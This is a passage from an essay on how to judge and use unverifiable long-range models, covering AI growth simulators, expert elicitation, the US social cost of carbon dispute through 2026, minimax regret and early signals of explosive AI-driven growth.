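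Visitors can change how much computing power full automation requires, how easily one task replaces another, how fast research improves chips and software, and how much it costs to build up computing capacity quickly. They can also choose whether displaced workers all find other tasks or all leave the labour force. They can separately turn on or off the effects of investors' uncertainty about AI and of companies' tendency to underinvest in research that benefits others. They can save and compare several runs.

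Putting sliders on a model's inputs lets a sceptic replace the builders' numbers in minutes, and the builders can't then dismiss the criticism by saying the critic didn't understand the model. But the builders choose each slider's range, so a critic can test only the values they allow. For example, a slider for the seepage at Yucca Mountain would presumably have stopped at 1 millimetre a year.

Features are harder to change. Users can sometimes remove a feature by setting a parameter to zero, but they can't add one that the builders left out. GATE has no technical progress outside AI. A user who thinks ordinary invention will keep adding 1 per cent a year would want output to be about 35 per cent higher after 30 years, but no slider lets them make that change. The model also leaves out the supply of training data and new kinds of work for people. It has no competition between AI companies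 because a single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions.

Epoch AI clearly states these omissions and its reasons for them. It left out AI's effect on general research partly because including it could make growth infinite, which the method of solving the model can't handle. Epoch AI thinks this omission may make its growth estimates too low, and that leaving out data may make automation arrive too early in the model. A visitor could try every slider and get a wide range of forecasts without learning how large either effect is.

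The AI 2027 forecasters had to write a new model to account for a shortage of chips for experiments. Aldana and colleagues note that the choice of features often reflects a judgement about what is relevant, measurable and available. A website could let visitors see that judgement by offering two or three models with different features side by side, but that would take much more work than adding a slider.

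### Checking the experts before asking them

Where no data exist, the modeller can ask specialists for probabilities instead of guessing alone. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this, and its main difficulty is deciding whom to believe. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organisers already know.

Each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time, for both the questions of interest and the test questions. The answers to the test questions give each expert two scores. Calibration is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are relative to the span of plausible answers. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, but is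 zero if calibration is very poor. The table shows three invented experts after 20 test questions. About two of the 20 true answers should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges.

| Expert | Share of the plausible span that a typical range covers | True answers outside the range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 4 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 66% |
| Vague | 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 34% |
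| Overconfident | 5% | 10 | 0.0001 | 2.38 | 0% |

A simple average would give the overconfident expert a third of the weight. Cooke's method gives that expert none, and the vague expert can't get the most weight just by being cautious about everything.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) describes the largest application of expert judgement to the distant future that bears on climate policy, which concerns economic growth up to 2300. Ten leading economists first answered test questions and did well on them. They then estimated growth in rich countries for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Most expected it to slow, but they disagreed about how uncertain the figures were. Nine gave a narrower range than a statistical model built on 118 years of data from 113 countries.

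Nobody knows whether the economists or the model had the better range. Test questions need known answers, so they concern the past or the near future, and an economist who is well calibrated about those may be badly calibrated about 2300. Milton Friedman's rule had the same weakness. The ten economists also learned much the same economics, so their agreement that growth will slow is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts. Test questions cannot measure how well an expert judges δ in Ramsey's formula, because δ has no right answer. The method is still better than a single modeller's private guess, because it gives a range and a record of where the range came from.

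### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree on how to interpret it before they see the result. Aldana and colleagues recommend it for showing how modellers' different assumptions lead to different conclusions.

Collaboration between researchers who disagree works well when data can settle the question. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they reanalysed the data together and both changed their conclusions, agreeing that the levelling-off was real but confined to the unhappiest people.

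The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with people who disagreed about whether AI might cause a catastrophe by 2100. The participants spent weeks exchanging arguments and identifying events that should change their minds, but ended almost as far apart as they had started. Much of their disagreement was about later decades, and no event in the next few years could do much to resolve it. The exercise still showed where they disagreed, which published disputes often fail to do. But it can miss an assumption that both sides share, such as the perfect competition that Romer objected to.

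### How the US government priced a ton of carbon

A long-running formal contest over a social science model concerns the social cost of carbon in the United States. It began when the Department of Transportation issued a fuel economy rule that put no value on cutting carbon dioxide. A federal appeals court sent the rule back in 2008 for that reason. The judges accepted that estimates varied but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero".

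From 2009, a working group from several agencies supplied a common set of figures. In 2010 it ran the three best-known integrated assessment models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, with the same population, income and emissions scenarios and the same range for climate sensitivity, then averaged their results at each of three discount rates. The shared inputs made some of the modelling choices visible, but the group left each model's damage function, the choice economists disagreed about most, as its developer had written it and averaged over the differences.

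Public comments in 2013 led the government to ask the National Academies, which advise it on science, for a review. The resulting report, *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), recommended splitting the calculation into four modules that specialists could check and replace separately. It also recommended documenting which features rested on evidence and which on judgement, and letting researchers run and modify the code. It proposed an update about every five years, with peer review, public comment and an independent panel.

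Two months later President Trump disbanded the working group. Agencies now counted mainly damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent, which cut the central figure from about $50 a ton to about $7. The figure fell because of decisions about whose losses to count and how much the future matters, which are largely value judgements. Nobody had found a mistake in DICE or FUND. In 2021 President Biden restored the group and an interim figure of about $51, and the EPA then rebuilt the calculation along the lines the National Academies had suggested.

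| Module | Method from 2010 | EPA's version of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Population, income and emissions | Five fixed scenarios with equal weights, extended by simple rules from 2100 to 2300 | Probability ranges up to 2300, which experts helped to set |
| Climate | Each model's own equations | One shared climate model |
| Damage | The functions inside DICE, PAGE and FUND | Average of three newer damage estimates |
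| Discounting | Constant rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 per cent | Rates that start at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 per cent and vary with growth, using Ramsey's formula |

The EPA's new estimates of the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 were $120, $190 and $340, depending on whether the discount rate started at 2.5, 2 or 1.5 per cent. Because the EPA published all three, users can see that lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly triples the estimate. It also listed many kinds of damage that the estimates omit, including most of the damage from extreme weather.

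### Where outsiders changed the calculation

Specialists who saw the new projections early got some of them changed. Ten demographers reviewed the population forecasts and objected that the range for world fertility in 2300, 1.66 to 2.23 children per woman, did not go low enough. The modellers lowered the bottom to 1.20. If fertility stayed at 1.66 for five generations, births would fall to about 31 per cent of their starting number, and at 1.20 they would fall to about 6 per cent. The demographers also got the modellers to treat migration as uncertain and to tie the limits on each country's population to its area. These changes mostly affected the projections after 2100, when there was the least data to judge them against.

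The seven official peer reviewers had less effect. In its published replies, EPA (2023) said it hadn't changed the core method between the draft and the final report. It expanded the sections on omitted damage, and it stopped calling its estimates "conservative" after the economist Catherine Kling pointed out that the word could mean either a low or a high figure. These changes described the estimates more honestly but left the $190 figure the same. The EPA said in its defence that most of the feedback asked for clearer explanations or proposed longer-term research.

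Kling also wrote that the report wasn't detailed enough for a careful technical review. The EPA responded by telling readers at the start of the report that the details were in the studies it cited. Another reviewer, Karen Fisher-Vanden, had asked for one technical document so that nobody would have to piece the method together from all the others. The choices are all public in principle, but an outsider who wants to check one assumption has to find the right paper first, and few people have the time.

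Fisher-Vanden found a deeper limit in the modular design, which is that users can replace a module only with one that has the same structure. The income projections come first and the damage module takes them as given, so users can't add a damage estimate in which heat permanently slows growth unless damages also feed back into income. In the comparison by Kopits and colleagues, the choice of whether heat permanently slows growth separated an estimate of $10 from one of $1,000. The National Academies had foreseen that modules might neglect such feedbacks, and the EPA left the feedbacks for later.

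She also noticed that some of the people who had advised the National Academies went on to produce the new estimates, and that some public comments came from experts who felt shut out. She wrote that a different group might have taken a different approach. Richard Newell, whose team tested the 800 climate equations, co-chaired the National Academies committee. He also headed Resources for the Future, the institute that organised the new projections and built one of the three damage models. Maureen Cropper, the other co-chair, and Chris Forest, a committee member, peer-reviewed the EPA's report. Resources for the Future told the EPA in *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) that the agency's draft represented "the best available science".

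None of this suggests bad faith, and few people understand these models well. But reviewers who helped to write the specification are more likely to check whether the EPA followed it than whether it was the right one. Fisher-Vanden complained that the report kept justifying its choices by citing the National Academies' recommendations.

### Withdrawing the figure

Kling had advised the EPA to say early on that it expected to revise the estimates, so that a later change wouldn't look "politically motivated". But the next change was political. In January 2025 President Trump again disbanded the working group and withdrew its documents. In May, Jeffrey Clark, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that the government no longer kept a uniform estimate. Even where a law required them to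 count emissions, he wrote, they should not put a dollar value on the harm, because the uncertainties were "too great".

His memo lists eight uncertainties, including future economic growth, world population, new technology and the right discount rate. The modellers had worked on most of these for years and agree that the doubts are large. But the first item is whether emissions are changing the climate at all, which the evidence settled long ago. The memo also argues that highly uncertain dollar figures mislead people when they appear beside more concrete costs. That is a fair worry about any single number, and Pindyck would share some of it. But an analysis that includes a company's compliance costs and leaves the climate column blank makes it easy for officials to treat the blank as zero, a value the court rejected in 2008.

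The economist Michael Greenstone, a leading advocate of the social cost of carbon, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. His research group built one of the EPA's three damage models, so he had a stake in the method.

Agencies followed the memo. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that the June 2025 proposal to repeal limits on power plants put no price on the extra climate damage. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and the basis for its climate rules. *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that the agency deleted passages disputing the science and relied instead on legal arguments. Critics of the repeal therefore have to argue mainly about what the law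 allows, and a better climate model would help them little. *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, from GAO, Congress's auditor, records the final rule on power plants on 1 October 2026.

So by late 2026 the most thoroughly reviewed model in this field no longer had an official role in the government that paid for it. Peer review, elicitation and public comment had improved the estimate, but they couldn't make an administration use it. An EPA web page, archived on the day before the change of president, lists the code, the replication files and the public comments, so a critic can still replace the discount rate or the fertility range and recalculate. Clark's memo contains no calculation to rerun. Researchers outside the government have also continued to produce estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, estimates that extra air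 pollution from repealing the standards for cars and power plants will cost about $780 billion on top of the climate benefits already lost.

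## How should one decide when the models cannot be told apart?

The officials who withdrew the American carbon price still had to decide whether to limit emissions from power plants. The town council has to choose a sewer size decades before anyone can tell which of the three curves was right. An unchecked model can help with such decisions even if its forecasts are wrong, as long as people are strict about what they use it for.

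### What an unchecked model is good for

*Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) is mainly about combat simulations that nobody could check against a real war. James Hodges, of the American research institute RAND, calls a model bad if it strikes the analyst as realistic enough but data contradict it or part of it is grossly implausible. He also calls a model bad if it is conjectural, meaning that no data settle whether it is right. Nearly every model of the year 2100 is bad in this second sense. Hodges admits that "bad" is a polemical word, and lists six legitimate uses for such models.

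| Use | Hodges's example |
|---|---|
| Organising data, or giving people a reason to collect them properly | A repair-scheduling program that shows where the Air Force's broken and working parts are |
| Running an automatic system that people judge by its results | A traffic model that controls how fast cars join a motorway |
| Showing that a policy wins even when the model favours its rivals (an *a fortiori* argument) | A model of spare parts that makes breakdowns look too predictable |
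| Prompting ideas that people then check elsewhere | A spreadsheet that suggests shipments to military planners, who may ignore it |
| Selling an idea | An architect's scale model |
| Training people | A train simulator with zebra stripes outside the side windows, because realistic telegraph poles distracted the trainees |

None of these uses requires the model's forecasts to be right. People most often go wrong when they use a model to prompt ideas, because it also produces numbers and they start to believe them. Hodges insists that a bad model can only suggest ideas. He imagines hiring his 15-year-old nephew to fill in the blanks on sets of briefing charts, then keeping the sets that somebody can plausibly explain. He thinks builders of combat models do much the same when they adjust a model until its output looks reasonable.

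A colleague at RAND told Hodges that some decisions need a specific number, such as the ratio of American to Soviet cuts in an arms treaty, and that people won't accept one without a model behind it. Hodges answered, borrowing from George Orwell, that a thing isn't right just because it is necessary. The same reply applies to Metcalf and Stock's argument that governments need some price for carbon.

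Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, suggest attaching a qualifier like "valid for exploratory analysis" to such models. This is sensible, though people tend to drop the qualifier when they quote a model's number in a speech.

### When the model's bias helps

The Air Force's models assumed that parts break down more predictably than decades of records show. This assumption favours a supply system that forecasts which parts it will need over one that simply reacts to breakdowns. If the reactive system does better even in the model, it should do better still in reality, where forecasting is harder. In this *a fortiori* ("all the more") argument, the false assumption strengthens the conclusion because the analyst knows which system it favours.

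JANUS, a combat simulation, was useful in the same way. In the simulation, new weapons worked as advertised, so a weapon that did badly would presumably do worse in battle, which gave the army a reason to reject it. A good result was never a reason to buy a weapon, because the weapon might still fail in battle.

To make an *a fortiori* argument for a policy, the analyst must show that the policy wins in the model, that reality differs from the model in a known direction, and that the difference helps the policy. Hodges warns against using the model itself to show the last of these, unless only its parameter values are in doubt. Complicated models make the argument harder, because nobody can tell in which direction their many errors bias the result. Hodges thinks such arguments are usually impossible to make.

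Climate policy offers a partial example. In the comparison by Kopits and colleagues, the lowest estimate of what a ton of carbon dioxide costs the United States was $10. It assumed that heat lowers output only temporarily, and it left out deaths. A measure that cuts emissions for $8 a ton is worth taking on that estimate, and more so if the damage lasts or deaths are counted. Officials could therefore adopt it without settling the dispute about growth. The argument doesn't help with a measure that costs $50 a ton, and it holds only if $10 is a true minimum. It may not be, because a few of the models that survived Newell and colleagues' tests implied slight gains from warming.

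Economists' models of AI can have a known bias too. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and copy itself. Between 2025 and 2045, Agent World's economy grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's. The model assumes that developers have solved AI's safety problems and that the transition costs nothing, so it favours agents, much as JANUS favoured new weapons. Its result therefore can't be a reason to build agents, though a result against them would have been a reason to reject them.

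Sytsma presents the figures as an upper bound on the benefits, not as a prediction. Forgoing agents until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought benefits outside the model, such as safety, worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. Someone who accepts the model but thinks the safety benefits exceed 2.8 times GDP can therefore reject agents, as long as the growth estimate isn't too low.

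### What each assumption buys

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has spent decades studying how much researchers can learn from data without doubtful assumptions. His method, which he calls partial identification, usually gives a range instead of a single figure. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) uses an example with three clinicians. The numbers of patients below are invented to match his ranges.

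| Clinician | Patients treated, out of 100 | Treated patients who survived | Survival rate if everyone had the treatment | Same rate, assuming the untreated would have done as well as the treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 40–70% | 57% |
| B | 60 | 20 | 20–60% | 33% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50–100% | 100% |

Nobody knows how clinician A's 30 untreated patients would have done with the treatment. If all of them would have died, the survival rate with everyone treated is 40 per cent, and if all would have lived, it is 70. Data on more patients of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

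If the three clinicians see similar patients, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 50 to 60 per cent. Clinician A's range is the narrowest of the three, but the result would be the same without it.

Researchers more often make the assumption in the last column, because it gives exact answers. But if the clinicians see similar patients, the rate can't be 57, 33 and 100 per cent at once, so at least one of those answers is wrong. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger.

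The town's population has no natural maximum, so any upper limit on its size in 75 years' time has to come from an assumption rather than from the data alone.

| Assumptions | Population after 75 years |
|---|---|
| None | Anything |
| The town never shrinks and never grows by more than 2 per cent a year | 50,000 to 221,000 |
| It also never adds more than 1,000 people a year | 50,000 to 125,000 |
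| It also can't exceed 100,000, because of the land | 50,000 to 100,000 |

Someone who believes the first two assumptions but not the third can use the range of 50,000 to 125,000. Friedman wanted economists to choose among equally well-supported hypotheses. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why they should choose one at all, when they could report the predictions of all of them.

The width of these ranges shows how much of a narrower forecast comes from assumptions. Manski adds in *Manski Acceptance speech Frontiers Award 18th edition* (2026) that economists who claim to know the best policy give society no reason to value research that would improve their knowledge. The usual complaint is that the ranges are too wide. A council can't do much with "50,000 to 221,000", and the statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose something similar for surveys in 1954, later thought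 the results too large to be useful.

Researchers often average models they cannot tell apart, but Manski thinks the main evidence for doing so is weaker than it looks. Climate scientists found that the average of several models matches past temperatures better than the individual models do on average. With squared errors, this is mathematically guaranteed for any set of models, however poor. If one model is too high by 1 degree and another by 3, their average squared error is 5, while the squared error of their average is 4.

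### Policies that survive many futures

The council can't decide what to build from a range alone. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, suggest looking for a policy that does reasonably well across the range. They write about deep uncertainty, in which the people involved don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests in many possible futures, rather than what the future will bring.

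In robust decision making, a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one policy. A person proposes a policy, and the computer searches for futures in which that policy does much worse than the alternatives. The person then revises the policy and tries again. The search for counterexamples is the most useful part because human planners tend to overlook awkward cases.

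Lempert and colleagues tried this on the question of how to combine economic growth with environmental protection over the twenty-first century. They judged the results by four different sets of values and found that no fixed policy did well under all of them. They arrived instead at a policy that sets a ten-year environmental target and adjusts each year to reach it, unless the cost goes above a limit. They then asked colleagues to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the policy against those too. It still did badly in a few futures, and they openly described accepting this risk as a bet. They present the work as a demonstration of the method, not as advice.

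The council could do something similar by laying pipes for 80,000 people now and buying the land for a second treatment plant. If the town stops growing at 95,000, the council will have spent a little too much, and if it heads for 221,000, the council can still build the plant. Either outcome would be tolerable for ratepayers, though not ideal.

### Minimax regret

Manski and others use a more exact rule, called minimax regret. A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the best policy for the world that turns out to be real. Under this rule, they choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The following example uses invented costs.

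| | Cost if damage is mild | Cost if damage is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong action | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak action | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Strong action loses 3 more than weak action if damage is mild, while weak action loses 7 more than strong action if damage is severe. The rule therefore chooses strong action, because 3 is the smaller of the two possible losses.

An economist willing to state probabilities would compare expected costs instead. If the chance of severe damage is *p*, weak action costs 10 × *p* on average, which is less than 3 when *p* is below 30 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of severe damage at 20 per cent would therefore choose weak action, contrary to the rule.

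Minimax regret is less cautious than choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case cost. If strong action cost 6 instead of 3, its worst case would still be better than weak action's (6 against 10), but its largest regret would be 6 and weak action's would be 4, so minimax regret would favour weak action. The two policies tie under minimax regret when strong action costs 5. They also tie at that cost for someone who thinks severe damage is as likely as not, so in this example declining to name a probability has the same effect as naming 50 per cent.

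Manski points out that the rule also favours mixtures. If the council can take 70 per cent of the strong action, with costs in proportion, the total cost is 2.1 if damage is mild and 5.1 if it is severe. The regret is 2.1 in both cases, lower than for either pure policy.

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the minimax-regret rule to 42 possible worlds, combining six climate models with seven discount rates from 1 to 7 per cent. They compared the best policies for each world, along with the option of doing nothing. The rule chose a policy based on a 2 per cent discount rate under all nine sets of costs and damages they tried, and warming peaked below 2°C in seven of the nine. They suggest that people who disagree about discounting might all accept the result, because it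 limits how badly the policy can turn out by anyone's standards.

The rule isn't neutral between those people, although that argument is attractive. A loss of 1 a year for ever adds up to 100 at a discount rate of 1 per cent and to about 14 at 7 per cent. Mistakes therefore tend to look largest when the discount rate is low, and the rule gives the most weight to the largest mistakes.

### Who chooses the worlds?

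The 2 per cent also depends on the list of worlds. If the list had started at 3 per cent, the rule could not have selected 2. DeCanio and colleagues left out zero because their equations have no solution there. In all 42 worlds, warming reduces output only while it lasts, so the list leaves out the possibility that heat slows growth permanently.

In the invented example, adding one more world can reverse the advice. Suppose there is a third world in which clean energy soon becomes cheap by itself. Strong action then costs 9, because the town is left with expensive equipment, and weak action costs nothing. The largest regret from strong action rises to 9 while the largest from weak action stays at 7, so weak action is now the better choice under the rule. This is true even if everyone gives the third world a 1 per cent chance, because the rule does not use probabilities.

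Adding a policy can have the same effect, even if the rule rejects that policy. Suppose someone suggests a gamble that gains 5 if damage is mild and loses 20 if it is severe. The rule rejects this gamble because its largest regret is 17. But the gamble raises the best possible result under mild damage, so the largest regret from strong action becomes 8 while weak action's remains 7. The rule therefore switches to weak action.

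Manski says that the list of worlds is subjective but not arbitrary, since it should contain whatever is credible given theory and data. He adds that decision theory cannot deal with possibilities nobody has thought of. Adding more worlds isn't a safe remedy, because a rule based only on the extremes is most sensitive to the strangest worlds on the list.

Sometimes people choose which possible worlds to consider for reasons other than credibility. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built its scenarios for advanced AI from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The staff removed the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into a few typical futures. They left out the possibility that anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale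 misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers.

This is a reasonable choice for scenarios meant to prompt discussion, a use Hodges would allow, and the staff explain it openly. But applying minimax regret to the remaining scenarios would make restricting downloadable models look better than it should, because none of them describes a future in which the restrictions turned out to be unnecessary.

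### Signs that come sooner

The council's plan to build in stages works only if the council finds out in time which way the town is heading. Total population is a poor guide because the three curves stay close together for years. The curves differ much sooner in the number of people the town adds each year.

| | Population after 10 years | Added in the next year | Population after 25 years | Added in the next year |
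|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 59,900 | 960 | 73,100 | 790 |
| Straight line | 60,000 | 1,000 | 75,000 | 1,000 |
| Constant 2 per cent | 61,000 | 1,220 | 82,000 | 1,640 |

After 25 years, the highest population is only 12 per cent above the lowest, but one curve has the town adding twice as many people a year as another. The price of building land might distinguish between the curves even sooner.

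Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs like this in the American economy. By a singularity he means growth above 20 per cent a year. In his model, whether one is possible depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs and goods. The growth models of AI differ over this same elasticity. If replacement is easy, several statistics should start changing long before growth takes off.

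| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast-growing productivity | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | No: prices fell 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s and 0.5 per cent from 2000 to 2012 |
| Capital grows faster than output | No |
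| Information technology and intellectual property make up more of the capital stock | Yes, but slowly |
| Wages grow faster | No: growth slowed from 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 per cent from 2000 to 2013 |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results and put a singularity about a century away or more. For capital's share, he extended a rise of about half a percentage point a year in a straight line until the share reached 80 per cent, around 2100. In a singularity the economy would speed up, so by using a straight line he partly assumed the answer. He warned that some of the rise may reflect housing or measurement errors. In an online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter thought the evidence counted against an early singularity but added that it came from a fairly small amount of short-term data.

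Poor measurement of free apps and better phones could also hide some growth. Nordhaus estimates that consumers' spending on information technology is about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Missing 10 points of productivity growth a year there would therefore hide 0.25 points overall, ten times the 0.025 points he calculates when dismissing the problem. That is still far too small to hide a singularity, but large enough to make the early signs of one hard to detect.

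His figures end between 2012 and 2014, before the current generation of AI. Jones and Tonetti reported this year that computers' share of business income had fallen, which suggests that the economy is still not moving towards a singularity, at least on that measure.

AI Frontiers proposed three newer tests in May 2026 to distinguish between the views of economists who expect little from AI and those who expect explosive growth.

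| Question | Sign of a large effect | Sign of a small effect | State in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which jobs can AI do? | Pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain | Copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up | Gaps not shrinking |
| Will institutions let it? | AI use speeds up in regulated sectors such as health care | AI use levels off there | Use below 10 per cent in most sectors |
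| Can AI do research? | Results grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers | Research productivity keeps falling | No upturn |

The sceptics were ahead on these readings, as AI Frontiers said, but AI Frontiers also pointed out that forecasts of explosive growth were never about 2026. Its test of research relies on slow measures, such as patents per dollar and success rates in clinical trials.

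Measures that respond faster have changed since then. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. People who expected a large effect had predicted this kind of evidence. It doesn't refute Acemoglu's division of work into easy and hard tasks, because easy tasks are those where success is easy to measure, and a computer can check a proof. Progress in a field where results are harder to check, such as drug development, would be a better test.

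The three growth scenarios by Korinek and colleagues will be testable sooner than most because they stop at 2030. A finance ministry could decide now what it would do about taxes and pensions under each one, and publish the decision. Popper similarly wanted scientists to agree beforehand on what would refute a theory.

With other choices, we would get no early sign of a mistake. A small but lasting effect of heat on growth could take decades to detect, and we can never determine the right δ for Ramsey's formula from statistics.
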